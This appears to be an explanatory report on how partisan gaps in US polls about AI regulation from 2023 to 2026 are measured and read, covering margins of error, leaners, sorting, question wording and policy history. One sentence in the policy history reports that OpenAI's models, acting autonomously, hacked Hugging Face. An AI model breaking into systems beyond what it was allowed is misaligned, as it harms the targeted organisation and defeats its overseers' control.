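# Partisan gaps in polls on AI regulation as an early warning of political polarization

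## What a partisan gap is and why it might warn of trouble

US pollsters who ask about AI rules usually report Democrats' and Republicans' answers separately, and the gap between the parties varies widely from question to question. *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a February 2026 survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, found that 88% of Democrats and 89% of Republicans favored mandatory labels on deepfakes (AI-generated images, video and audio). *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a June and July 2026 survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, found that 80% of Democrats but only 58% of Republicans thought government had done too little to regulate AI.

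The contrast matters to anyone who wants AI safety laws to last. If support for these laws comes to depend on party, the party that likes them less may attack them and, once in power, undo them. Climate policy is a precedent, because the parties were once closer on it and then split. The questions are whether the partisan gap on AI has grown since 2023, and whether a growing gap is a useful early warning that a law is in danger.

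### Defining the gap

A partisan gap is the share of Democrats giving an answer minus the share of Republicans giving it, in percentage points. If 70% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans favor a rule, the gap is 15 points. A negative gap means that a larger share of Republicans than Democrats gave the answer. The deepfake question has a gap of −1, and the question about government doing too little has a gap of 22.

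The size of a gap doesn't show how popular a rule is. A 20-point gap can separate 90% support from 70%, or 55% from 35%, and a politician would read those two results very differently. Among likely voters in Georgia in October 2026, 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted government to do more to regulate AI, a gap of 21 points. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026) presented this as common ground, which is fair because majorities of both parties agreed.

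The size of the gap on AI regulation also depends on the question. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), which covers one sample of voters from May 2026, the gap was 6 points on whether rules should put protecting the public ahead of innovation and about 20 points on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries. The Annenberg question asks people to judge what the government has done, and a Republican is president, so some of the 22-point gap may reflect opinions of the president rather than of AI rules.

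Polarization is the process by which supporters of the two parties move apart on an issue. A single poll cannot show it, because it measures opinion at only one time. If the gap grows between two polls, people may have changed their minds about the issue, or they may have kept their views and changed their party to match, which political scientists call sorting. Suppose each party has 100 supporters, 60 of whom favor an AI law, so the gap is zero. Then ten Republicans who favor the law become Democrats, and ten Democrats who oppose it become Republicans. Now 70% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans favor the law, a gap of 20 points, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI.

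A gap also does not show that party loyalty causes the difference. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, found in April 2025 that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. They had expected a divide because the parties differ over government regulation of business in general. But after they adjusted for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age, party made no significant difference. This is a demanding test, because ideology and party overlap so heavily in the United States that adjusting for ideology removes much of the difference between the parties. Still, the 12-point gap may reflect an old disagreement about regulation and nothing specific to AI.

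Backlash is organized or mass opposition that a policy itself provokes and that would not otherwise have arisen. A Republican who dislikes an AI law because they have always disliked business regulation is not part of a backlash. Reversal is the repeal, revocation or gutting of a rule after its adoption. A rule is gutted when its text survives but it loses its force, for instance because an agency stops enforcing it. Backlash and reversal can occur separately. A law can survive years of angry opposition, and a new president can cancel an order that few voters noticed.

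### Who counts as a Democrat or a Republican

To measure a partisan gap, pollsters have to sort respondents by party. They typically ask people whether they think of themselves as a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. Many then ask the independents whether they lean toward one of the parties, and call those who say yes leaners.

Some pollsters count leaners with the party they lean toward. The AP-NORC Center (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 1,117 adults in May 2026. It counted 486 as Democrats and 412 as Republicans, including leaners, which left 219 who were independent, named another party or gave no answer. Annenberg appears to do the same, and only 157 of its 1,320 respondents in the summer of 2026 fell outside the two parties. The Center Square, a news service, calls people who lean neither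 way when asked "true independents", and its June 2026 poll of 2,585 voters included 297 of them. By contrast, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has separate columns for Republicans, Democrats and independents, and does not include leaners in the party columns.

Counting leaners (independents who lean toward a party) as partisans can change the gap even when no one's opinion changes. In a hypothetical poll, 24 of 30 declared Democrats and 15 of 30 declared Republicans favor a rule, so the gap is 80% minus 50%, or 30 points. If the poll also counts ten leaners on each side, and six of each ten favor the rule, Democratic support falls to 75%, Republican support rises to 52.5%, and the gap shrinks to 22.5 points. Anyone who compares a poll that includes leaners with one that leaves them out may mistake this difference for a trend.

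### The early-warning argument

The case for watching the gap depends on a chain of events in which each step makes the next more likely. The table lists the steps and where to look for evidence of each.

| Step | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|
| An AI safety law passes | The legislative record |
| The public comes to identify the law with one party | Polls on which party people associate with the issue or trust on it |
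| The other party's voters turn against the law | Polls that repeat the same question over time |
| Politicians gain by attacking the law | Speeches, campaign spending and election results; polls only indirectly |
| A legislature, a president or a court weakens or removes the law | Statutes, orders and rulings |

The second step leads to the third through what political scientists call a party cue, a signal from a party's leaders about which side of an issue its supporters should take. Few voters will read an AI law. If they hear that the other party wrote it and their own party wants it repealed, that will be enough for many of them to form a view.

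Polls can therefore track the middle of the chain. Some evidence suggests that the public mostly does not yet tie AI rules to a party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 election to Donald Trump, would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 22% of each party's supporters answered "about the same", compared with 6% or 7% on immigration. In the autumn of 2026, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The partisan gap is only a rough measure of the next step, voters turning against a law, because most AI polls ask about proposals or regulation in general rather than a law in force.

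Political gain is harder to see from a poll, though pollsters can ask voters how they would react to a politician's position. In a December 2025 survey for the campaign group Demand Progress, 61% of Democratic voters said they would be less inclined to back a Democratic member of Congress who voted to ban state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. Such answers are weak evidence about elections, because it is easy to tell an interviewer that AI will decide your vote, but in the polling booth the issue competes with prices, immigration and everything else.

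Polls that show only the middle of the chain could still be useful. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the four steps after a law passes has a 70% chance of following from the one before. All four steps would then happen about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). If polls show that the other party's voters have already turned against the law, only two steps remain, and the chance of completing the chain rises to 49%. The law's supporters would have this warning before any repeal vote, while they could still amend the law or recruit allies in the other party.

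The argument has two weaknesses. First, a partisan gap may exist before any law passes, in which case it cannot be a reaction to one. Second, a law can be undone even when the gap is small, for example by industry lobbying or a change of president, with little public involvement.

### US AI policy by party, 2023 to 2026

Federal AI policy since 2023 has consisted largely of presidential orders, fights over state laws and voluntary promises. President Joe Biden, a Democrat, signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It was meant to establish guardrails, safety testing requirements and civil rights protections, according to Mondaq's *Navigating The Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* (2026). An executive order needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. Trump, a Republican, canceled Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office,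 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). It was one of 78 orders and memoranda he revoked in that document, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. In the opening section of the January 20 order, Trump gives diversity programs, the border and climate policy as reasons and does not mention AI. On January 23, he signed a separate order directing agencies to favor AI innovation and reduce regulatory burdens.

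The next fight was over preemption, a federal measure that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules. In 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, championed it in the Senate, where later versions tied it to federal broadband money. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, sponsored the amendment, and 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had opposed the moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republicans thought their states already had valuable AI rules, and some feared for the broadband grants. The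 tally exaggerates the Republican revolt, because Democrats were united against the moratorium and the Republican majority was slim, so a handful of dissenters was enough to defeat it, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

Trump then pursued the same aim without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. In the order, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he described Biden's approach as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, restricted some federal funding for states that do not comply, and proposed a national framework to override conflicting state laws, according to *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025)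 in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. Opponents in both parties objected to the order, but the bill to block it came from Senate Democrats led by Ed Markey, CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reported. Days before Trump signed the order, however, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had avoided taking a position on the Republican effort to block state rules, Common Dreams reported.

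Events in the summer of 2026 gave mixed signs of whether AI regulation was becoming a partisan issue. In July a new federal proposal against state AI laws singled out a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination that was no longer on the books (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The same month, members of both parties introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. They cited an incident in which OpenAI's models, acting autonomously, had hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). In early August the leading AI companies met officials at the White House to settle how the federal government would treat the most advanced models (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

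On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The companies agreed to internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as the formal adoption of self-regulation by industry. Mark Warner, a senior Democratic senator, called Trump unserious about the risks, and Democrats in Congress kept asking for stronger protections (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). Trump's side still supports some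 enforcement. In November the Justice Department formed a second task force, to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving the misuse of AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

By then Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, taking seven Senate seats from Republicans, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). The new Congress sits from January 2027, but Trump keeps the veto and has promised to use it, so a federal AI safety law will almost certainly need his agreement. If Democrats pass AI bills and Trump vetoes them, voters will see much more clearly where each party stands, and they could come to identify AI rules with one party before any law takes effect.

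## Measuring the gap and separating a trend from noise

The partisan gap on AI will vary from poll to poll even if nobody changes their mind, because each poll interviews a different sample of people. The published margin of error is a poor guide to the size of this variation because it usually applies to the whole sample, whereas a gap compares two smaller groups and a trend compares two gaps.

### The margin of error on a gap

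The sampling variance of a gap measures how widely the gap would scatter if a pollster repeated the same survey many times with new respondents. The formula is:

Var(gap) = deff × [pD(1 − pD)/nD + pR(1 − pR)/nR]

pD and pR are the proportions of Democrats and Republicans who gave the answer (0.7 for 70%), nD and nR are the numbers of Democrats and Republicans interviewed, and deff is the design effect. The terms inside the brackets are the variances of the two parties' results. We add them because the errors are independent. If the poll happens to reach unusually pro-regulation Democrats, that doesn't affect which Republicans it reaches. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 standard errors.

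Some people are harder to reach than others, so pollsters count the answers of underrepresented groups more heavily. This makes the sample more representative but the results less precise, because a few heavily weighted people can move them. The design effect measures this loss of precision. It is an estimate's actual variance divided by the variance it would have in a simple random sample of the same size. If w is each respondent's weight and n is the number of respondents, the design effect from weighting is roughly n × Σw²/(Σw)². For example, if half the respondents have a weight of 1.7 and half a weight of 0.3, it is about 1.5. According to Langer Research's *MoE Machine*, an online calculator, 1,000 interviews with a design effect of 1.5 are only as precise as 667 unweighted ones. Langer also says that many published polls leave out the design effect and so understate their margins of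 error.

For a change between two independent polls, the variances add again:

Var(change) = Var(gap in poll 1) + Var(gap in poll 2)

If the two polls are alike, the margin on the change is therefore about 1.41 times (√2) the margin on either gap.

In a poll of 1,000 adults that includes 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans, with 70% support in each party and a design effect of 1.5, the variance of the gap is 1.5 × (0.21/400 + 0.21/400) = 0.001575. The standard error is therefore about 4 points, which gives a margin of error of about ±8 points for the gap and about ±11 points for a change in the gap from one such poll to another.

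When a pollster publishes a margin of error for each party, a reader can calculate the margin on the gap by squaring the two margins, adding them and taking the square root. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives ±2.6 points for the 1,826 Democrats and ±2.8 for the 1,513 Republicans in a June 2026 survey, which makes about ±3.8 on the gap. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 1,198 Democrats and 882 Republicans in April, with margins of ±3.8 and ±4.3, which makes about ±5.7. AP-NORC's smaller samples explain only part of the difference. The published margins also imply a design effect of about 1.7 or 1.8 for its party groups, compared with about 1.2 or 1.3 for Pew's.

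### What a poll of 1,000 or 5,000 can detect

A true change equal to the margin of error has only about an even chance of showing up as statistically significant, because sampling error will push the estimate below the threshold half the time. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which requires a true effect of 2.8 standard errors, as Gelman (2018) explained in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. The table applies this standard to polls where each party makes up 40% of respondents, support is 70%, and the design effect is 1.5.

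| Adults in each poll | Margin on the gap | Margin on the change | True change with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±8 points | ±11 points | 16 points |
| 2,500 | ±5 points | ±7 points | 10 points |
| 5,000 | ±3.5 points | ±5 points | 7 points |

Two polls of 1,000 can thus detect a large split between the parties but will usually miss its early stages. If the gap truly grew by 5 points, they would show a significant change only about one time in seven. The estimated change would then be too large, since it must reach 11 points to count as significant. Gelman notes that significant results from weak studies generally tend to be far too large. Even two polls of 5,000 would detect a 5-point change only about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require nearly 10,000 adults in each poll.

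Some surveys have samples of about 5,000, such as the Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026 described in *Methodology* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), but many AI polls are much smaller. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys of about 1,300 adults, the share who thought government had done too little to regulate AI rose between the spring and summer of 2026 from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. The gap fell from 24 points to 22. If the surveys are treated as separate samples with Annenberg's design effect of 1.67, the margin of error on that change is about ±10 points, so the gap could have shrunk by as much as 12 points or grown by as much as 8.

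### Interviewing the same people twice

Annenberg's surveys are more precise than this calculation suggests, because 1,241 people took part in both. When a panel reinterviews the same people, much of the sampling error cancels out. If the first sample includes unusually worried Republicans, the second includes them too. For a full panel, the variance of the change is roughly 2(1 − r) × Var(gap), where r is the correlation between people's answers in the two waves. With a correlation of 0.5, the ±11 points in the example of 1,000 adults falls to about ±8.

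Annenberg calculated the change among all adults both by treating the waves as separate samples and by following individuals. Following individuals reduced the margin of error from about ±4.7 points to ±3.7 on whether government had done too little, and from about ±5 to ±3.5 on opposition to local data centers.

Panels can also show whether a gap grew because people changed their opinion of AI or because they changed party. An analyst can compute the gap in the later wave twice, first with the party each person named at the start and then with the party they name now. If the gap grows only in the second calculation, the growth comes from people changing party. But people drop out of panels (7% did between Annenberg's two waves), and those who stay may start paying more attention to AI because they are repeatedly asked about it. A standing panel also doesn't guarantee repeat interviews. Pew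 draws a sample from its panel for each survey, so two Pew surveys may include mostly different people.

### Errors that a bigger sample does not fix

Polls have other errors besides sampling error. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on Gelman's blog, describes a study by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman that compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 state-level US elections. The total error was about twice what most reported margins implied. Gelman agreed in the comments that doubling the margin is not a sound general rule, since bias does not shrink as samples grow, and a small, careful survey can be more accurate than a huge, careless one. Polls on AI rules are harder to check than election polls because there is usually no vote on the same question to compare them with.

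Pollsters recruit, weight and question people differently. The University of Massachusetts Amherst poll of April 2025 found a 12-point gap on strict regulation of AI, and Annenberg found a 24-point gap in early 2026 on government having done too little. The two polls asked different questions, so these results don't show that the gap doubled in a year. The Massachusetts poll asked whether government should regulate AI strictly, according to Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, whereas Annenberg asked people to judge the government's record. Answers to Annenberg's question can also shift when policy does, because people may want less of a policy once government does more of it, which political scientists call a thermostatic reaction.

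**Leaners.** Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* found that in 2025, 27% of adults called themselves Democrats and 27% Republicans, while 20% were independents who leaned Democratic and 15% independents who leaned Republican. If a pollster counts leaners as partisans, over a third of each party's group are therefore people who first called themselves independents. CBS News/YouGov (2026) reported independents separately in May 2026, and its weighted sample had more independents (706) than Democrats (602) or Republicans (614). Leaving leaners out shows the views of committed partisans more clearly but makes the gap noisier. With Gallup's proportions, a poll of 1,000 adults like the one above would have a margin of error on the gap of about ±9.5 points without leaners and ±7.4 with them.

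**Sorting.** Party support has shifted enough recently for sorting to move a gap by a few points. Gallup found that between 2024 and 2025 the share of adults who leaned Republican fell by three points and the share who leaned Democratic rose by three. Suppose that out of 100 adults there are 45 in each party, and that 36 of the Democrats (80%) and 27 of the Republicans (60%) favor an AI law. If three Republicans who favor the law become Democrats, support rises to 81% among Democrats (39 of 48) and falls to 57% among Republicans (24 of 42), so the gap grows from 20 points to 24. Gallup attributes the shift to an unpopular president, so the people who moved may have had typical views on AI, and the gap would then change less.

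**Ceilings.** When nearly everyone supports a rule, there is little room for a gap. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey in which 97% of Americans agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. If the two parties were equal in size and made up the whole sample, the gap could be no larger than 6 points (100% against 94%). A ceiling can also create a false trend. Say 90% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans favor a rule. If half the opponents in each party then change their minds, support rises to 95% and 90%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5, even though the same fraction of opponents switched in each party. One remedy is to compare odds, meaning supporters divided by everyone else. The Democratic odds are 2.25 times the Republican odds before the change and 2.1 times after it, so by this measure the parties are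 almost as far apart as before.

**"Don't know" answers.** In early 2026, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans told Annenberg that the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI. Most of this 10-point gap reflects uncertainty rather than disagreement about federal power. In each party, 15% preferred the states, while 28% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were unsure. Among people who chose a side, 79% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans picked the federal government, a gap of about 3 points. The original gap could disappear as Republicans make up their minds, or grow if the undecided follow their party's lead.

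**Agreement bias.** Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. YouGov tested this in Britain by randomly giving respondents different versions of a question about helping Ukraine. When the options were "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount", 17% said the government was doing too little. When respondents were asked whether they agreed that the government wasn't doing enough, 22% to 24% did. The bias wouldn't change a partisan gap if both parties were equally prone to it, but *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) found that its size varies across samples and topics. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans truly favor strict AI rules. If the agree/disagree format adds 5 points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans, the measured gap is 5 points instead of 10.

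Rules are more popular when a question doesn't mention their possible drawbacks, and the parties may weigh a particular drawback differently. Vigers and Lall reported that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans would keep AI safety and data security rules even if AI developed more slowly. An older survey by the advocacy pollster America's New Majority Project raised a more serious drawback, the possibility of China leading in AI. Before respondents considered it, 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development, a gap of −2 points. After they considered it, support among all Americans fell from 66% to 50%. More Republicans (47%) than Democrats (37%) thought Chinese leadership in AI was a greater danger than rapid development at home, so mentioning China may open a gap that wouldn't appear with a simpler question. For instance, if support for the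 limits fell 12 points among Democrats and 20 among Republicans, the gap would go from −2 to 6.

Changing the stated downside of regulation can also make polls hard to compare over time. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, compares two polls by the firm Change Research. In March 2025 the stated downside was that American companies might become less competitive globally, and in April 2026 it was that the United States might lose its lead to China. Majorities preferred stricter rules both times, which suggests that support is robust, but a change in the partisan gap between the polls could come from the wording alone.

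A conjoint experiment can measure such trade-offs more systematically. Researchers show people hypothetical policies whose features vary at random and ask which they prefer. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method in seven countries, including the United States, and found that people on average favored safety over innovation. Repeating such an experiment every year and splitting the American results by party would show whether Democrats and Republicans were starting to weigh these trade-offs differently.

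### Direction, intensity and priority

Most of the gaps above are in direction, meaning which side people take. Two parties can agree on direction and still differ in intensity (how strongly people hold their view) or priority (how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues). Concern about AI is separate from all three. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that by 2025 the two parties were equally concerned but still differed on regulation.

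The partisan gap in which side people take and the gap in how strongly they feel can move in opposite directions. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to new local data centers rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, so the gap narrowed from 18 points to 15. Strong opposition rose from 37% to 54% among Democrats and from 24% to 36% among Republicans, so that gap widened from 13 points to 18. Neither change in the gap is statistically significant, but an analyst who looked at only one measure could report that the parties were converging or splitting, depending on which one they chose.

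Intensity and priority help predict backlash because a small group that cares a great deal can damage a law more than a large group that mildly dislikes it. For example, 75% of each party might favor an AI law, while 3% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans would vote against a candidate for supporting it. The partisan gap in support would be zero, but a Republican politician would have a much stronger reason than a Democratic one to attack the law.

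### Rules for reading a trend

The best evidence is a same-question series, meaning two or more polls by one pollster that use the same wording and the same kind of sample. If a pollster overstates Democratic support by 4 points every time, the gap is always 4 points too large, but the change in the gap is correct. The analyst has to check that the method stayed the same. Fox News (2026) notes that its surveys before January 2024 were by telephone only and that the wording of its online questions may differ slightly. A Fox series that crosses that date might therefore show a jump caused by the change in method rather than a change in opinion.

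A longer series is better than two polls, mainly because one odd result at the start or end is easier to spot. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* says that gradual movement across several polls can be evidence of a real trend even if each step falls within the margin of error. The extra polls improve precision only slightly. Fitting a straight line through five evenly spaced polls of 1,000 adults gives a margin of about ±10 points on the total change, compared with ±11 for the first and last polls alone.

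Averaging the gap across several questions also helps. Political Wire (2017) quoted a Pew finding that the average partisan gap across ten political questions had grown from 15 points to 36 since 1994. An average depends less on the quirks of any one question. It also reduces sampling error, though not as much as ten separate polls would, because the same people answer all the questions. If the errors on the ten gaps have a correlation of 0.3, the margin of error for a change falls from ±11 points on one question to about ±7 for the average, compared with ±3.5 for ten independent polls. The analyst should choose the questions before looking at the results. Among 20 questions on which the gap hasn't changed, about one will show a significant change by chance, and an analyst who chooses afterward may pick that one.

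Finally, anyone reporting a gap should say which way each party moved. A gap can grow by 10 points because Democratic support rises from 70% to 80% or because Republican support falls from 60% to 50%, but only the Republican decline looks like voters turning against a law. A rise in one party's support also doesn't show that a gap has closed. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found some indication that partisan differences were shrinking in the fact that most Republican local officials had come to support regulation, but the differences would have shrunk only if Democratic support had risen by less.

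The absolute size of the gap can hide a reversal between the parties. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of each party with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Between 2024 and 2026, that share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The absolute gap shrank from 16 points to 13, but the signed gap (the Democratic share minus the Republican share) went from −16 to 13.

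## Support for AI rules by party since 2023

The partisan gap on AI rules probably narrowed between 2023 and the summer of 2025. The trend since then is less clear. Several polls from 2026 show a gap of about 20 points, but their questions differed from those in the earlier polls. The few questions that pollsters have repeated and reported by party show no clear change.

### Questions that pollsters repeated

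In July 2023, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,057 adults and asked the roughly three-quarters who had heard of ChatGPT whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating chatbots or not far enough. *Most Americans haven’t used ChatGPT* (Pew Research Center, 2023) reports that 75% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans answered "not far enough", a gap of 16 points. Governing (2023) reported that 39% of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats had the opposite worry. When Pew asked a similar question in 2024, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans worried that the government would not go far enough, a gap of 9 points (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, 2025).

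The narrowing of the party gap from 16 points in 2023 to 9 in 2024 is weak evidence that the parties converged, because Pew changed the question. In 2024 it asked all adults, asked about AI in general rather than chatbots, and let people say they were unsure. The unsure option probably matters most. The share answering "not far enough" fell from 67% to 58%, but the share answering "too far" also fell, from 31% to 21%. Among people who chose a side, "not far enough" therefore rose from 68% to 73%. If the unsure option had drawn the same proportion of people from both answers in both parties, it would have cut the gap from 16 points to about 13 without anyone changing their mind, and sampling error could explain the other 4 points.

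*To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) described the 2024 answers as judgments of what the government had already done, but Pew had asked what people feared it would do. This matters because questions about the government's record produce much larger partisan gaps. The regulation findings that Gottfried and colleagues highlight from Pew's February 2026 survey are about confidence in the government and in companies, so they do not extend the comparison.

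The polling firm Echelon Insights asked voters the same question in July 2023 and August 2025. They chose between the view that government regulation of AI is necessary to protect the public interest and the view that it could do more harm than good to a new industry. In August 2025, voters overall favored regulation by 59% to 27%, and Republicans favored it by 57% to 31% (James and Elbaum, 2025, *How Do American Voters Feel About AI?*). Support had grown most among Republicans since 2023, so the gap between the parties narrowed. James and Elbaum give no Democratic figure, but it can be estimated from the totals. If each party made up 40% of the sample, and between 50% and 59% of independents favored regulation, then Democratic support was between 61% and 66%, which is 4 to 9 points above Republican support.

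Echelon's polling is the best evidence on general support for regulation, partly because of its timing. By August 2025, Trump had been back in office for seven months and had canceled Biden's AI order, yet Republican voters were more favorable to regulation than they had been under Biden.

Local officials moved the same way even earlier. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* compares two waves of a survey of local policymakers, one in 2022 and one in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The share who wanted AI regulated rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. If the two waves had a similar mix of parties, support rose by less than the overall 18 points among everyone else. For example, if 40% of the officials were Republicans, support rose by about 13 points among the others, and the gap between the two groups shrank by about 12. These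 officials were reacting to a new technology rather than to a law, so their answers are weak evidence of how Republicans would respond once rules took effect.

The most useful series of polls on specific rules comes from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. Before answering, respondents read a short briefing on each proposal and the strongest arguments for and against it, all reviewed by experts on both sides. The program surveyed more than 3,600 registered voters in spring 2024, according to RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025), then 1,202 adults in July and August 2025 and 2,509 adults in February 2026. Overall support for requiring AI programs to pass a government test before they make life-changing decisions, such as those about health care or hiring, was 81% in 2024, 79% in 2025 and 78% in 2026. The table shows results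 by party for five proposals, taken from the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and the Program for Public Consultation (2026).

| Proposal | Democrats, 2025 → 2026 | Republicans, 2025 → 2026 | Gap, 2025 → 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government test before use | 81% → 82% | 84% → 78% | −3 → 4 |
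| Government audits of AI already in use | 78% → 77% | 82% → 73% | −4 → 4 |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign ads | 78% → 83% | 83% → 85% | −5 → −2 |
| Labels on deepfakes | 81% → 88% | 83% → 89% | −2 → −1 |
| Treaty against autonomous weapons | 77% → 82% | 75% → 81% | 2 → 1 |

The average gap on these proposals went from about −2 points to 1, a change well within sampling error. On tests and audits, Democratic support hardly changed while Republican support fell, by 6 points for tests and 9 for audits. This is what would happen if Republican voters were starting to turn against government oversight of AI. The drop on audits is larger than sampling error would usually produce, but it is also the largest of the ten changes in the table, and such a change is often partly due to chance. Republican support for the other three proposals rose, so any real decline is in support for letting the government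 inspect software rather than for AI rules in general.

Differences between places also matter because members of Congress answer to states and districts. In 2025, 85% of people in the most Democratic states favored the test before use, compared with 74% in the most Republican states, even though Republicans nationally were slightly more supportive than Democrats. In May and June 2026, the program surveyed 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts. Support for a new federal AI agency ranged from 66% to 85% among Republicans across these places, and from 76% to 89% among Democrats.

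Other repeated questions provide less evidence about the partisan gap. Annenberg's two 2026 surveys, the first of which is *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, show no clear change in the gap on whether government has done too little. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of adults who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. In Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, the share of likely voters who thought the government needed to regulate AI rose from 61% in March 2026 to 64% in September.

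The Quinnipiac and Rasmussen figures combine respondents from all parties, so they cannot show whether the partisan gap grew. But they make a collapse in Republican support unlikely. If Republicans were a third of Quinnipiac's sample and their support had fallen by 10 points, support among everyone else would have had to rise by more than 12 points to produce the overall increase.

### Single polls from 2025 and 2026

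Most of the recent poll questions were asked only once. Fox News (2026) interviewed 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported on a poll of 1,000 likely Georgia voters in October. Vanderbilt University interviewed 1,032 adults in February 2026, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*. Reuters/Ipsos asked about stricter regulation in a national poll in October 2026.

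The AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, tested more rules than anyone else. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters. The institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans among them. With groups of that size, the margin of error on any one gap between the parties is about ±9 points.

| Poll | Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
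|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Export controls on AI software and hardware | 61% | 72% | −11 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | National-security tests of the most capable models | 56% | 65% | −9 |
| Vanderbilt, February 2026 | Regulate AI | 56% | 61% | −5 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards rather than no regulation | 82% | 77% | 5 |
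| Fox News, May 2026 | Protect the public rather than promote innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Program for Public Consultation, February 2026 | A new federal AI agency | 85% | 79% | 6 |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| University of Massachusetts Amherst, April 2025 | Strict regulation | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | Stricter regulation | 80% | 61% | 19 |
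| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026 (Georgia) | Government should do more, rather than companies regulating themselves | 82% | 61% | 21 |
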